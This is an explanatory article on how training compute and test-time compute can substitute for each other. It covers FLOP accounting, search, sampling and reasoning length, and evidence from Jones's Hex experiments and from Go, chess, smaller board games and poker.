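# Exchange rates between training compute and test-time compute

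## What an exchange rate between training and inference compute is

An AI system uses computation at two stages. Developers first train it by adjusting the parameters of a neural network (the numbers that fix its behaviour) over a large body of text or a long series of games. People then run the trained network to get an answer, a move or a prediction. This second stage is called inference. More computation at either stage tends to give better results, and within limits more of one can make up for less of the other. The exchange rate between training compute and inference compute is how much more computation each answer needs to stay as good when the training run shrinks by a given amount.

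*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, makes the same distinction but uses the terms training-time scaling and test-time scaling. "Test-time compute" is a common synonym for inference compute. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) made an early measurement of the exchange rate using the board game Hex and found that a tenfold increase in training compute replaced about a 15-fold increase in test-time compute.

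### Counting the operations

The unit of compute is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To process one token the network makes a forward pass, in which each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. A network with N parameters therefore spends about 2N operations per token. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change, and this costs about twice as much as the forward pass. That makes 6N operations per training token, the estimate that Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, derived and that most later work has kept. For a model trained on D tokens:

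- training compute ≈ 6ND
- inference compute ≈ 2N for each token the model generates

OpenAI's GPT-3, described in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), had 174.6 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Six times the product of those numbers is 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP, the training compute OpenAI reported.

Both formulas leave out some compute, mainly part of what is needed for attention, the operation that relates each token to the earlier ones. For GPT-3 and its contemporaries this part was usually under a tenth of the total, but it grows with the length of the text. In Kaplan and colleagues' formula, it equals the 2N term once the context length is about twelve times the network's width, so 2N is an undercount for very long pieces of reasoning. Some models, called "mixture-of-experts" models, use only a fraction of their parameters on any one token. For these, *Hugging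 Carbon* (2026), a study of training emissions, replaces N with the number of active parameters.

Reinforcement learning after pretraining, in which the model generates answers and learns from their scores, also counts as training, although much of it consists of running the model. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) adds up one forward pass (2N) to generate each token of an answer, another to check it against a reference copy of the model, and the usual 6N to learn from it, for a total of about 10N per generated token.

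Game-playing programs run their network many times before each move, so their inference compute per move is the compute for one forward pass multiplied by the number of positions they examine. Jones reports that a network with 500,000 parameters, which uses about 500,000 FLOP per forward pass, was enough for perfect play in Hex on a 9 × 9 board. If it searches 64 positions, that network uses about 32 million FLOP per move.

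These quantities differ so much in size that researchers compare them by ratio. A factor of ten is one order of magnitude, or OOM; 2 OOM is a factor of 100, and 1.5 OOM is a factor of about 32. Each OOM has the same width on a logarithmic axis, so the step from 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP is as wide as the step from 10²³ to 10²⁴. Multiplying by a constant, such as the 2 or the 6 above, shifts a curve on logarithmic axes without changing its slope, so an analyst who miscounts every forward pass by the same factor of two still gets the right exchange rate.

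### Three ways to spend more on an answer

**Tree search** is the oldest of the three, and modern game programs usually use a form of it called Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS). The program builds a tree whose nodes are positions and whose links are moves. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes the Go program AlphaGo Zero, which stores three numbers for each link: the probability the network initially gave the move, how many times the search has passed through the link, and the average value of the positions found beyond it.

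Each step of the search starts from the current position. The program *selects* a path by repeatedly taking the move with the highest sum of average value and a bonus. The bonus is proportional to the move's first-sight probability divided by one plus its visit count, so it favours plausible moves that the search has hardly tried. When the path leaves the existing tree, the program *expands* the tree by adding the new position and *evaluates* it with a single run of the network, which returns probabilities for the next moves and an estimate of who will win. It then *backs up* the result by adding one to the visit count of every move on the path and including the new estimate in each move's average.

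During self-play training, AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 search steps per move, which took about 0.4 seconds, and chose its move according to the visit counts. Each step calls the network once, so doubling the number of nodes in the search doubles the compute.

**Repeated sampling** means drawing k answers from a model and keeping one or a few. It suits language models because they can give a different answer each time they run. How much it helps depends on how the answers are chosen. If a program can check each answer, as a test suite checks code, one correct answer is enough, and the natural measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples is correct. A model that solves a problem in 1% of independent attempts has a pass@100 of about 63%. When checking every answer is impractical, a filter has to pick n of the k answers to submit, and the measure becomes n@k, the chance that a correct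 answer is among the n. A poor filter can discard the correct answer, so extra samples eventually stop helping.

**Longer reasoning** uses the compute within one answer. The model writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering, and each additional token requires another forward pass. Ten times as many tokens take roughly ten times as much compute, or somewhat more once the text is long enough for attention to add noticeably to the total. Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) surveyed the available techniques in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, written for the research organisation Epoch AI. They could not fit a curve to longer reasoning, partly because people either used a chain of thought or did not. Models trained to reason at adjustable length have since made it possible to vary the amount of reasoning.

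### Elo ratings

To say that two budgets give "the same performance" one needs a measure of performance. For a language model it is often the share of test questions answered correctly. Games are more awkward, because a player's results depend on the opponent. The usual solution is the Elo scale, which gives every player a number such that the difference between two numbers predicts the result between them. If one player's rating is d points above the other's, the stronger player's expected score is

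1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where a win counts as one and a draw as a half. Equal ratings give 50%. A lead of 200 points gives about 76%, and a lead of 400 gives about 91%, or odds of ten to one. Each further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten again, which makes Elo a logarithmic scale of the odds of winning.

Only the differences between ratings affect the predictions. Adding 1,000 to everybody's rating would predict the same results, so Jones could set perfect play at zero and give weaker players negative ratings. The scale also assumes that strength is transitive. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A should beat C even more often. This assumption fails completely in rock-paper-scissors, so ratings for that game carry no information.

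### The iso-performance curve and its slope

Suppose a researcher trains many versions of a system with different amounts of compute, runs each with different amounts of inference compute, and plots every combination on logarithmic axes, with training compute on the horizontal axis and inference compute on the vertical axis. A line through all the points of equal performance is called an iso-performance curve, and is like a contour line on a map, which connects points of equal height.

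Only the efficient part of such a contour matters for the trade, where using less of one kind of compute requires using more of the other. Villalobos and Atkinson point out that a system can get worse while using more of both. For instance, a developer who builds a larger model with a fixed amount of training compute must train it on less data, and beyond some size this makes the model worse.

The curve slopes downwards on that part, and its steepness is the exchange rate. This is the number of OOM of inference compute that one must add to keep performance unchanged when training compute falls by one OOM. A high rate means that inference compute is a poor substitute for training compute. Some authors give the inverse, the OOM of training compute added per OOM of inference compute saved, so a rate of 1.5 appears as 0.67. By the definition used here, Jones's trade of a factor of 15 in inference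 compute for a factor of 10 in training compute is a rate of about 1.2, since 15 is about 1.2 OOM.

The simplest case is one in which each kind of compute adds a fixed amount of performance per OOM:

performance = a · log₁₀(training) + b · log₁₀(inference) + constant

Cutting training compute by one order of magnitude (OOM) loses a points. Each OOM of inference compute adds b points, so making up the loss takes a/b OOM. For example, if a is 30 and b is 20, a tenfold smaller training run loses 30 points, and 1.5 OOM of inference compute, about 32 times as much per answer, restores them. The rate is a/b from any starting point, so every iso-performance curve is a straight line with the same slope.

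The curves of equal performance can be straight even when performance does not rise in a straight line. If the right-hand side of the formula is passed through an S-shaped function, so that scores level off near 0% and 100%, points that had equal scores still have equal scores, and a/b is unchanged. In general, the exchange rate at any point is the gain from a small increase in log training compute divided by the gain from an equal increase in log inference compute. This rate can be constant even where both gains are shrinking, as long as they shrink by the same proportion.

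### Span, and marginal against average rates

The span is the range of compute over which training and inference compute can be exchanged at a useful rate. Inference compute has a minimum for a given network, because a program must draw at least one sample or search at least one node. At high inference compute, adding more may stop helping because the filter is imperfect or the network never proposes the right idea. The span can be stated in orders of magnitude (OOM) of training compute, inference compute, or both.

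"Useful" needs a number. Villalobos and Atkinson drew the line at a marginal rate of 6 to 1, where the marginal rate is the one that applies to the next small step. They also found that the rate generally varies across the span, so that an average over the whole of it can mislead. An invented curve shows how far the two can part. Each row cuts training compute by a further factor of ten:

| Training compute cut by | Inference compute added in total | Rate for the latest OOM | Average rate from the start |
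|---|---|---|---|
| 1 OOM | 1 OOM | 1 | 1 |
| 2 OOM | 3 OOM | 2 | 1.5 |
| 3 OOM | 8 OOM | 5 | 2.7 |
| 4 OOM | 20 OOM | 12 | 5 |

With a limit of 6 on the marginal rate, the span here is 3 OOM of training compute against 8 OOM of inference compute. Applying the same limit to the average rate would also admit the fourth row, where the average is 5, even though that row requires 10¹² times more inference compute for the last factor of ten in training compute. A marginal limit of 3 would end the span after two rows and lower the average to 1.5. An average rate therefore means little without the span it covers, and that span depends partly on the limit the analyst chose.

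### One answer and all answers

Everything so far concerns the compute used for a single answer, which is tiny compared with training compute. For GPT-3, Villalobos and Atkinson compare about 3 × 10²³ FLOP for training with about 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP for "a single inference", a ratio of a trillion to one. By a single inference they mean one forward pass, which yields one token. An answer of 1,000 tokens takes about 3.5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, so about 900 million such answers would use as much compute as the training run.

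They also offer a rule of thumb, based on models published since 2012, that the compute for one forward pass is close to the square root of the training compute, with a good deal of scatter. This makes sense because compute-efficient training increases parameters (N) and tokens (D) at similar rates, as *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) notes in summarising earlier scaling laws. If D grows in proportion to N, training compute (6ND) grows as N², while the compute for a forward pass grows only as N. A developer who shrinks the training run by shrinking the model therefore also reduces the compute per token, so a rate counted in tokens differs from one counted in FLOP.

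Over a model's working life, inference can use more compute than training, because the model is trained once but runs inference at every use. Villalobos and Atkinson give an example in which 300 million people each send one 1,000-token query a day for a year, which requires about 110 trillion forward passes. Training a model of GPT-3's size on the amount of data now thought efficient for it, about 3.5 trillion tokens, takes a tenth as much compute. GPT-3's actual training run was much shorter, and the same year of queries would have used about 120 times as much compute as that run.

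The exchange rate applies to a single answer, so whether a trade saves compute overall also depends on how many answers the model gives. If GPT-3's developers could have cut its training compute tenfold at a rate of 1.5, they would have saved about 2.8 × 10²³ FLOP, but each 1,000-token answer would have needed about 32 times as much compute. The extra inference compute would have used up the saving after about 26 million answers. A laboratory asking its model a few thousand hard questions would stay far below that number, while the 300 million users in the example would pass it in a little over two hours.

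## The Hex experiments

Measuring an exchange rate requires training many versions of one system, which takes a great deal of compute for large language models but little for small board games. Jones did all the training for the Hex study in about 500 hours of GPU time on rented consumer hardware. The study was meant to test whether results on small boards predict results on large ones. Jared Kaplan, lead author of the 2020 scaling laws for language models, suggested also measuring the trade-off while the work was under way.

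### Why Hex

In Hex, two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their two sides wins. The rules are simple, but playing well is hard, and computers did not overtake people on large boards until 2020.

A Hex board can be almost any size, so an experimenter can make the game harder without changing its rules. Hex is also easy to program for a graphics card, which can play many games in parallel. Chess, Go and shogi have minor rules, such as castling in chess, that make fast implementations complicated and prone to bugs.

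Hex is useful for measuring strength mainly because small boards are solved. An existing program, MoHex, plays perfectly on boards up to 9 × 9, so the best possible performance is known. Jones therefore stopped at 9 × 9.

Moving first is a large advantage in Hex. People usually offset it with the "pie rule", which lets the second player swap sides after the first move. Jones left the rule out and instead had every pair of programs play equal numbers of games with each colour. Without the rule, a perfect first player always wins, so two perfect players would each win half their games.

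### About 200 models and 2,800 snapshots

The training method was AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero that learns other two-player games in much the same way. The program plays against itself, using a tree search to choose its moves. The search usually finds a better move than the network would pick on its own, so the network is trained to match the search's choices and to predict the winner. The improved network then makes the next round of searches stronger. In Jones's runs, the search always had 64 nodes.

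He trained about 200 models on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. He varied training compute by changing the length of the runs and the size of the networks, which ranged from one layer with a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. Larger boards got bigger networks and longer runs. He capped training compute at 10¹² FLOP on the smallest board and 10¹⁷ FLOP on the largest. On 9 × 9, a single graphics card could train a near-perfect player in a little under three hours.

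Jones saved up to 21 copies of each network during training, spaced evenly in the logarithm of compute. This gave about 2,800 snapshots, including players weaker than the final one from each run.

To rate the snapshots, he had each one play 1,024 matches against every other snapshot for the same board, half of them as black. These roughly 700 million matches took another 100 hours of graphics-card time. He set zero on the Elo scale at perfect play by having the top snapshots play MoHex, and they were about evenly matched. Each of these comparisons used 128 games, enough to estimate a win rate to within about 7 percentage points, or roughly 50 Elo. That error is small compared with the gap of nearly 1,900 Elo between perfect and random play on the largest board.

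### What training compute buys

With the search held at 64 nodes, each training run traces a rough S-curve. The network starts at random play, improves steeply for a while, and levels off at a height that depends on its size. Taking the best snapshot at each amount of training compute gives what Jones calls the compute frontier. He described the frontiers for all seven board sizes with one set of equations, where b is the board size and C is training compute in FLOP:

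- starting level = −270 · b + 570
- rising part = 510 · log₁₀(C) − 430 · b − 4,400

The frontier stays flat at its starting level, then rises until it reaches perfect play at zero Elo. On the 9 × 9 board, it starts at −1,860 Elo, begins to rise at about 4 × 10¹² FLOP of training compute, and reaches perfect play at about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. The useful range of training compute is therefore a little over 3.6 orders of magnitude.

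In the rising part of the curve, Elo increases by about 500 per order of magnitude of training compute on every board. Doubling training compute therefore adds about 150 Elo, which corresponds to winning about 70% of games. Jones rounds this to two wins in three and notes that a toy game of drawing random numbers gives the same odds. Each extra row and column shifts the rise to the right by 430/510 of an order of magnitude, so perfect play takes about seven times as much compute each time the board grows by one row and column.

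Curves fitted to the small boards predicted the frontiers of the larger ones, and the error fell roughly exponentially as the fit included more boards. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes similar scaling with training compute in Connect Four and Pentago. Elo rises in a nearly straight line with log training compute over several orders of magnitude, which is one of the two conditions for a constant exchange rate.

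### Varying the search

Jones also measured how Elo responds to search. A program can use a different tree size in play than in training, so Jones took snapshots from training on the 9 × 9 board and re-evaluated them with trees of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512 nodes. With one node, the program does almost no look-ahead and relies on the network's initial output.

Larger search trees made the same network much stronger. Each snapshot's Elo again followed an S-curve when plotted against the log of test-time compute, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then levelling off.

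From these results he drew iso-performance curves through the cheapest combinations at six Elo levels, from −1,500 to −250. On logarithmic axes they were close to straight, parallel lines, and one equation summarised them:

log₁₀(test) = −1.2 · log₁₀(train) + 0.004 · Elo + 29

Here "test" is the compute spent on a move. If Elo stays fixed and training compute goes up tenfold, the right-hand side falls by 1.2, so test-time compute can fall by a factor of 10^1.2, or about 16. Jones's figure of about 15, or 1.18 orders of magnitude, is within the range that rounding allows, since any value from 1.15 to 1.25 rounds to 1.2 and gives a factor of about 14 to 18.

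The equation is easier to compare with other results when solved for Elo:

Elo = 300 · log₁₀(train) + 250 · log₁₀(test) − 7,250

Each tenfold increase in training compute adds 300 Elo, while each tenfold increase in test-time compute adds 250. One order of magnitude of training compute is therefore equivalent to 1.2 orders of magnitude of test-time compute. A player with ten times the test-time compute of an otherwise identical opponent should win about 81% of games.

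An OOM of training is worth 300 Elo here, where compute per move stays the same, and about 500 on the frontier, where part of the gain comes from additional test-time compute. The number of nodes is fixed at 64 along the frontier, but the best networks get bigger as the training budget grows, and a bigger network uses more compute at every node.

The equation predicts ratios reliably but absolute amounts poorly. If the coefficient 1.2 is off by 0.05, then at a log training compute of 16, the predicted test-time compute is off by 0.8 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about six.

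### A worked example

For example, if a Hex program searches 8 nodes per move and its network needs 500,000 FLOP per node, it uses 4 million FLOP per move. At Jones's rate, a program trained with a tenth as much compute would need 15 times as much compute per move, or 60 million FLOP, to play equally well.

The number of nodes this compute allows depends on the network. If the best network for the smaller budget is the same size as before, 60 million FLOP is enough for 120 nodes. If the best network is a quarter of the size, each node needs only 125,000 FLOP, so there is enough for 480. In that case the number of nodes rises 60-fold, or 1.78 OOM, while the compute per node falls fourfold, or 0.60 OOM. The exchange rate uses the difference, 1.18 OOM.

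Counting nodes instead of FLOP would have given a rate of 1.78 for the same pair of programs. Jones counted FLOP, so his figure already accounts for a larger network needing more computation per node. A developer can use it to see how much computation is traded, but not directly how large a tree to build.

The example also shows the limits of the exchange. If the developer instead trains longer to save inference compute, the same network allows a saving of at most a factor of 8, because the search has 8 nodes and cannot go below one. At the rate of 1.18, reaching that limit takes about six times the training compute, after which further training makes the program stronger but does not reduce its inference compute. In the other direction, cutting training compute by a second factor of ten would require 900 million FLOP per move. Even with the smaller network, that is 7,200 nodes, far beyond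 the 512 that Jones tested.

### Where the straight lines bend

A straight line cannot be the whole story, because the S-curves have flat ends. Villalobos and Atkinson replicated and extended the experiment with Jones's data and code, evaluating agents of different sizes with different numbers of nodes, and they fitted a formula that allows for the ends:

Elo = E + S₁(log C) + S₂(log M)

C is training compute, M is the number of nodes in the search, and E is a constant. S₁ and S₂ are separate S-curves, each flat at first, then rising at a steady slope, then flat again. Fitting determines where each curve's two bends lie and how sharp they are.

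The formula explains why the lines are straight and where they stop being straight. Measured in nodes, the exchange rate at any point is the slope of the training curve S₁ divided by the slope of the search curve S₂. The rate is constant where both curves are in their steady middle part, because both slopes are constant there. It falls where training has begun to flatten but search has not, because cutting training then loses little Elo, which a small amount of extra search can replace. It rises sharply where search has flattened first. Converting from nodes to FLOP also accounts for how the network's size changes with training compute, as in the worked example.

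Villalobos and Atkinson found that the trade-off kept the same shape among weaker players but changed near perfect play. The table puts their figures beside the straight-line estimate:

| Playing strength | Inference compute exchanged | Training compute exchanged | Rate | Inference factor for a tenfold cut in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (Villalobos and Atkinson) | just over 1.6 OOM | 1 OOM | 1.6 | 40 |
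| −1,500 to −250 Elo (Jones) | 1.18 OOM | 1 OOM | 1.18 | 15 |
| Near perfect (Villalobos and Atkinson) | 1.1 OOM | 1.6 OOM | 0.7 | 5 |
| Perfect (Villalobos and Atkinson) | none | none | no exchange | none |

The rates in the first and third rows are averages over the whole span at that strength.

Near the top of the table's range of strength, extra compute improves play more when used for search than for training. Villalobos and Atkinson attribute this to a limit on network size: larger networks alone could not get past about −500 Elo, where a player would score only about 5% against a perfect opponent. Going further took more search. Perfect play requires both S-curves to be at their upper ends. One pair of training and test-time budgets achieves this with the least compute, and reducing either budget loses strength that increasing the other cannot restore.

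The bend conflicts less with Jones's straight lines than it may seem to, because the two analyses hold different things fixed. To isolate the effect of tree size, Villalobos and Atkinson kept only models that followed one rule for how network size grows with training compute. Jones looked for the player that needed the least compute, whatever its architecture. His lines therefore also include gains from training a smaller network for longer, which saves compute at every node. Villalobos and Atkinson measured this trade separately in the Hex data and found that combining it with changes in tree size gave a span close to the sum of the two separate spans. The extra gains may be why Jones's lines stay straight over a range where the gains from tree size alone would have begun to run out.

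For a task that no system is close to mastering, the figures between 1.2 and 1.6 seem a better guide than the 0.7, because the 0.7 comes from a region where more training adds almost nothing.

### Predicting the curve for one network

The S-curve for search would be more useful if a few cheap measurements could predict the rest of it. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, tried this on one of the Hex snapshots, a network with two layers of 128 neurons. Their formula starts from a power law, which is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, and lets the line change direction smoothly at one or more "breaks". With a single break it reads:

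y = a + b · x^(−c₀) · (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁·f)

Here y is Elo and x is the number of nodes. The constant a is the limit that y approaches, and b sets the starting height. The slope depends on c₀ before the break at x = d and on c₀ + c₁ after it. The larger f is, the more gradual the change in slope. Villalobos and Atkinson built their two S-curves from a function of the same family.

Caballero and colleagues fitted the formula to some tree sizes, checked it against held-out ones, and report that it extrapolated accurately. The snapshot had trained with 64 nodes throughout, so every difference in Elo along the curve came from search at test time. The curve had the same shape whether they counted nodes or FLOP.

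This is modest evidence, because Jones ran each snapshot at ten tree sizes and the one-break formula has six adjustable constants, so it could hardly fail to fit. Caballero and colleagues point out that with enough breaks the formula can fit any smooth curve, which is why they judge it by its predictions. When they applied it to a network learning four-digit addition, the break came at about 415 training examples, and they could extrapolate accurately only when they included some results from runs with at least 720. If the same holds for search, measurements from the steep part of a Hex curve would not be enough to predict where the curve flattens, which is where extra search can no longer replace training.

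### How much the result can bear

The experiment gives strong evidence about cause and effect. When Jones re-ran a snapshot with a larger tree, the network's parameters stayed the same, so the extra search must have caused the gain. He also controlled training compute, varying the size of the network and the length of the run while keeping the learning rate and most other settings the same. Comparisons between commercial language models are rarely this well controlled, because two models that differ in training compute usually differ in their data and training methods too.

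The fixed settings may have skewed the results. A learning rate that suits a network of 1,024 neurons may not suit one of 16, and a poor match at one end would change the slope of the training curve and therefore the exchange rate. The search also used a single setting for how readily it explores unpromising moves, which may work better at 64 nodes than at 512. A bug in the calculation of one constant in the search, still present in the published code, probably affected the results and pushed the exploration setting away from its usual value. Villalobos and Atkinson worked from the same code and data, so their agreement on the rough size of the rate is not independent confirmation.

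All the networks also learned from 64-node searches, so the experiment gives the exchange rate for using more or less test-time search with networks trained that way. A developer who expected to run very large searches might train differently, for instance with larger trees and fewer games, and these lines don't show the exchange rate for that case.

The results may also not extend beyond Hex. The largest training budget was 10¹⁷ FLOP, about three million times less than GPT-3's. The search was Monte Carlo tree search, which relies on exact rules for what each move does and a definite winner at the end, and most questions that people put to a language model have neither. Jones had expected a given improvement in play to need a much smaller increase in test-time compute than in training compute. He suggested that the two were nearly equal because search works on one position while training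 has to cover all of them, an explanation that does not depend on Hex. But he cautioned that the smoothness of the results might be peculiar to a game with such simple rules.

The known ceiling, perfect play, is the hardest of these limits to account for. It made the measurements easy to interpret by giving the Elo scale a fixed zero, but it also forced every curve to flatten near that zero, because neither kind of compute can help once play is perfect. The fall in the rate from 1.6 to 0.7 could therefore mean that search becomes more effective relative to training as players get stronger, or only that these networks reached the ceiling before the search did. Data from a 9 × 9 board cannot separate the two explanations, because the strongest players there are always the ones closest to perfect play.

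## Evidence from chess, Go, poker and other games

Chess and Go are unsolved, so their best programs may still have room to improve, unlike the best Hex players on a 9 × 9 board. This makes them good games in which to look for the relation between training and test-time compute found in Hex. Finding it requires measuring how fast strength rises with training compute and how fast it rises with search, both on the same family of programs, but most experiments outside Hex have measured only one of the two.

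### Go and chess with search on and off

After AlphaGo Zero's longest training run, about 40 days and 29 million games of self-play, Silver and colleagues entered the network in a tournament as two players. One used the full tree search, with 5 seconds per move on a machine with four TPUs (Google's chips for neural networks), and reached 5,185 Elo. The other played the move the network gave the highest probability, without search, and reached 3,055. By the Elo formula, a gap of 2,130 points means odds of about 200,000 to one. Such odds are too long to measure in direct play, so the figure depends on games against opponents of intermediate strength.

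Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) ran a similar comparison in chess in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, using AlphaZero and the open-source program Leela Chess Zero. The table also gives a rough average of the rating gain per order of magnitude of search, measured from one network evaluation to the full search. For Go, this average assumes about 10,000 search steps in 5 seconds, which is half the speed of AlphaGo Zero's smaller network. Ratings from different games can't be compared.

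| Program | Network's first choice | With search | Search steps | Gain | Average gain per OOM of search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (Go) | 3,055 | 5,185 | about 10,000 | 2,130 | about 530 |
| AlphaZero (chess) | 1,777 | 2,470 | 400 | 693 | about 270 |
| Leela Chess Zero (chess) | 2,292 | 2,858 | 400 | 566 | about 220 |

The chess averages are close to the 250 Elo per OOM that Jones found in Hex, but this may well be a coincidence. Chess has draws, which pull results towards 50% and shrink rating gaps. The gain also depends on what counts as "no search". AlphaZero reached 1,992 Elo when it used only its estimate of who would win. To choose a move that way, a program has to compare the positions after each legal move, which is already a shallow search. Measured from that baseline, the full search added 478 points instead of 693.

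Two points also can't show the shape of the curve between them, so these averages would hide any decline in the gain from each doubling of thinking time at long time controls. If that gain halved there while the gain from training stayed the same, the exchange rate would double.

Thinking time is an imperfect measure of search. Ruoss and colleagues found that the chess engine Stockfish 16 was rated 2,935 when it spent 1.5 seconds on a position as a whole, but 2,711 when it spent 50 milliseconds on each legal move separately, which took about the same total time. Searching the whole position presumably let it drop bad moves early and look further into good ones.

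There isn't enough evidence to convert AlphaGo Zero's 2,130 Elo points into an amount of training. At Hex's 300 Elo per OOM they would be worth 7 OOM, but nothing shows that Go has the same slope. The learning curve that Silver and colleagues published follows players that search for 0.4 seconds per move, so it does not show how fast the raw network improves.

Comparisons with older versions don't isolate the effect of training compute either. The raw network rates just below AlphaGo Fan (3,144), which beat the European champion using search and later ran on 176 graphics processors in the tournament. A better network had therefore replaced nearly all the benefit of that search. But the network also had a better design. In a separate test, two changes to its architecture added about 600 Elo each. More training compute explains only part of the improvement, and the published ratings do not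 show how much.

### Training slopes in Connect Four and Pentago

The training slope is well measured for smaller games. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, trained AlphaZero agents on Connect Four and on Pentago, in which players try to line up five pieces on a board whose quarters rotate. They varied network width from 4 to 256 neurons, repeated every run with six random seeds, and rated 1,326 Connect Four agents and 714 Pentago agents.

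They expressed strength as a positive number γ, chosen so that player i's expected score against player j is γᵢ / (γᵢ + γⱼ). Elo is then 400 · log₁₀(γ), plus a constant. A steady gain of c Elo points per order of magnitude of some resource is therefore equivalent to a power law in which γ grows as that resource to the power c/400.

| Quantity | Connect Four | Pentago |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent of strength in network size, with ample training | 0.88 | 0.87 |
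| Exponent of strength in training compute, at the best network size | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Exponent of the best network size in training compute | 0.62 | 0.63 |

The third row follows from the first two. At the best size, strength grows as both N^0.88 and C^0.55, so N must grow as C^(0.55/0.88), or about C^0.62. The trends held until players came close to perfect play.

The exponents for the two games are close to each other but well below the exponent for Hex. An exponent of 0.55 corresponds to a gain of 220 Elo for each tenfold increase in training compute, compared with about 500 Elo in Hex, where the exponent is about 1.3. A player with ten times its opponent's training compute would score about 78% in Connect Four and 95% in Hex. Neumann and Gros could not explain the difference, but they suggest it may come from the games themselves or from the networks, since they kept the number of layers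 fixed while Jones varied depth and width together.

They did not trade search against training, and the missing slope leaves the exchange rate wide open. As on the Hex frontier, the measured slope includes the benefit of larger networks, which use more compute per move. In Connect Four the network grows by 0.62 OOM for each OOM of training, so if a and b are the Elo gained per OOM of training compute and of compute per move:

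a + 0.62 · b = 220

The data fit both b = 100, which gives a = 158 and an exchange rate a/b of about 1.6, and b = 200, which gives a = 96 and a rate of about 0.5.

### Games in which larger networks play worse

The training slope is not always so regular. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, a later study by Neumann and Gros, covers Connect Four and Pentago again and adds Checkers and Oware, a game of sowing and capturing seeds. In Checkers and Oware, playing strength rose with network size up to a point, then fell. In Oware, at least, the networks had not reached perfect play, since players trained with other settings reached higher ratings. Every player used 300 search steps per move, in training and in matches.

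The proposed explanation starts from Zipf's law, under which the nth most common item appears about 1/n times as often as the most common one. Words in a language roughly follow this law, and so do positions in board games, because a few opening positions lead to a vast number of later ones. In Connect Four, the networks made the smallest errors on the most frequent positions, even though those early positions are the hardest to solve by calculation. Larger networks generally had lower errors. This resembles a theory of language models in which models learn tasks in order of frequency, and larger models learn more of the less common ones.

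Checkers and Oware don't follow the pattern because their games converge on a fairly small set of endings, so some late positions are among the most frequent. The larger networks became more accurate on these late positions and less accurate on early positions that matter more to the result. The evidence for this explanation is mostly that the unusual position frequencies and the drop in playing strength occur in the same games.

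Past the turning point in these games, shrinking the network makes the player stronger and reduces the compute needed to run it, so there is no trade-off between training compute and test-time compute.

Neumann and Gros also varied how often trained players of Connect Four, one of the well-behaved games, chose a move other than the one their search ranked highest. When the players rarely did so, they repeated the same popular lines, and the slope of strength against network size changed even though the quality of their moves did not. The way researchers set up matches can therefore account for part of a measured training slope.

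### The poker claim

The best-known claim about search replacing scale comes from Noam Brown, who built poker programs at Carnegie Mellon University before working on reasoning models at OpenAI. Brown says a brief search in poker helped as much as scaling up the program roughly 100,000-fold. In his lecture slides, *RL for LLMs* (2026), he attributes his scaling graph for "a medium-sized poker game" to *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017).

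A poker program of that period computed a complete strategy in advance. Full no-limit Texas hold'em has 10¹⁶¹ decision points, so the program solved a simplified game that grouped similar hands into "buckets" and treated each bucket as one hand. More buckets meant a larger and more accurate stored strategy. In search, which Brown and Sandholm call subgame solving, the program solves the rest of a hand in finer detail once play reaches a certain point. Because the opponent's cards are hidden, the program can't treat the rest of the hand as a separate game. If a player always bluffs in one situation, for example, the opponent can steer play towards it. Safer versions of the method limit this risk by accounting for what the opponent could have earned in other situations.

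Brown and Sandholm measured "exploitability", the amount a strategy loses to an opponent who plays perfectly against it, compared with an unbeatable strategy. The unit is a thousandth of a big blind (a fixed forced bet) per hand, and lower is better. They used three cut-down versions of hold'em:

| Game | 200 buckets, no search | 2,000 buckets, no search | Most buckets tested, no search | 200 buckets with the best search |
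|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small flop hold'em | 88.7 | 37.4 | 9.1 (30,000 buckets) | 9.6 |
| Large flop hold'em | 283.7 | 165.2 | 41.4 (30,000 buckets) | 49.1 |
| Turn hold'em | 684.6 | 465.1 | 345.5 (20,000 buckets) | 113.3 |

In the two flop games, adding search to the smallest strategy helped nearly as much as making the strategy 150 times larger. Interpolating between the measured sizes gives an equivalent increase of about 140 times in the small game and 110 times in the large one. These figures are measured results or very close to them.

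The factor of 100,000 probably comes from turn hold'em, where even the largest stored strategy was three times as exploitable as the smallest one with search, so finding a match requires extrapolation. If each further tenfold increase in buckets cut exploitability by the average proportion seen so far, a stored strategy would match the smallest one with search at about 180,000 times its size. Using only the second of the two measured steps gives about 560,000.

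The second answer is impossible, because turn hold'em has only about 55 million distinct situations per betting sequence at the point where the bucketing applies, which is 276,000 times the 200 buckets. With that many buckets, the game would no longer be simplified and exploitability should fall almost to zero. The real curve therefore has to bend downwards before then, and the match should come earlier than a straight extension suggests. A factor of around 100,000 is plausible, but it is far outside the 100-fold range that Brown and Sandholm tested in that game.

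The factor also applies to the size of one part of a stored strategy, not directly to training compute. The tables don't count the operations used for search, so the test-time half of the exchange rate is missing. The show notes to Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, an interview with Brown, give a different figure, equating one "unit" of test-time compute with a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase in size. That figure can't serve as an exchange rate until someone specifies how much compute a unit is.

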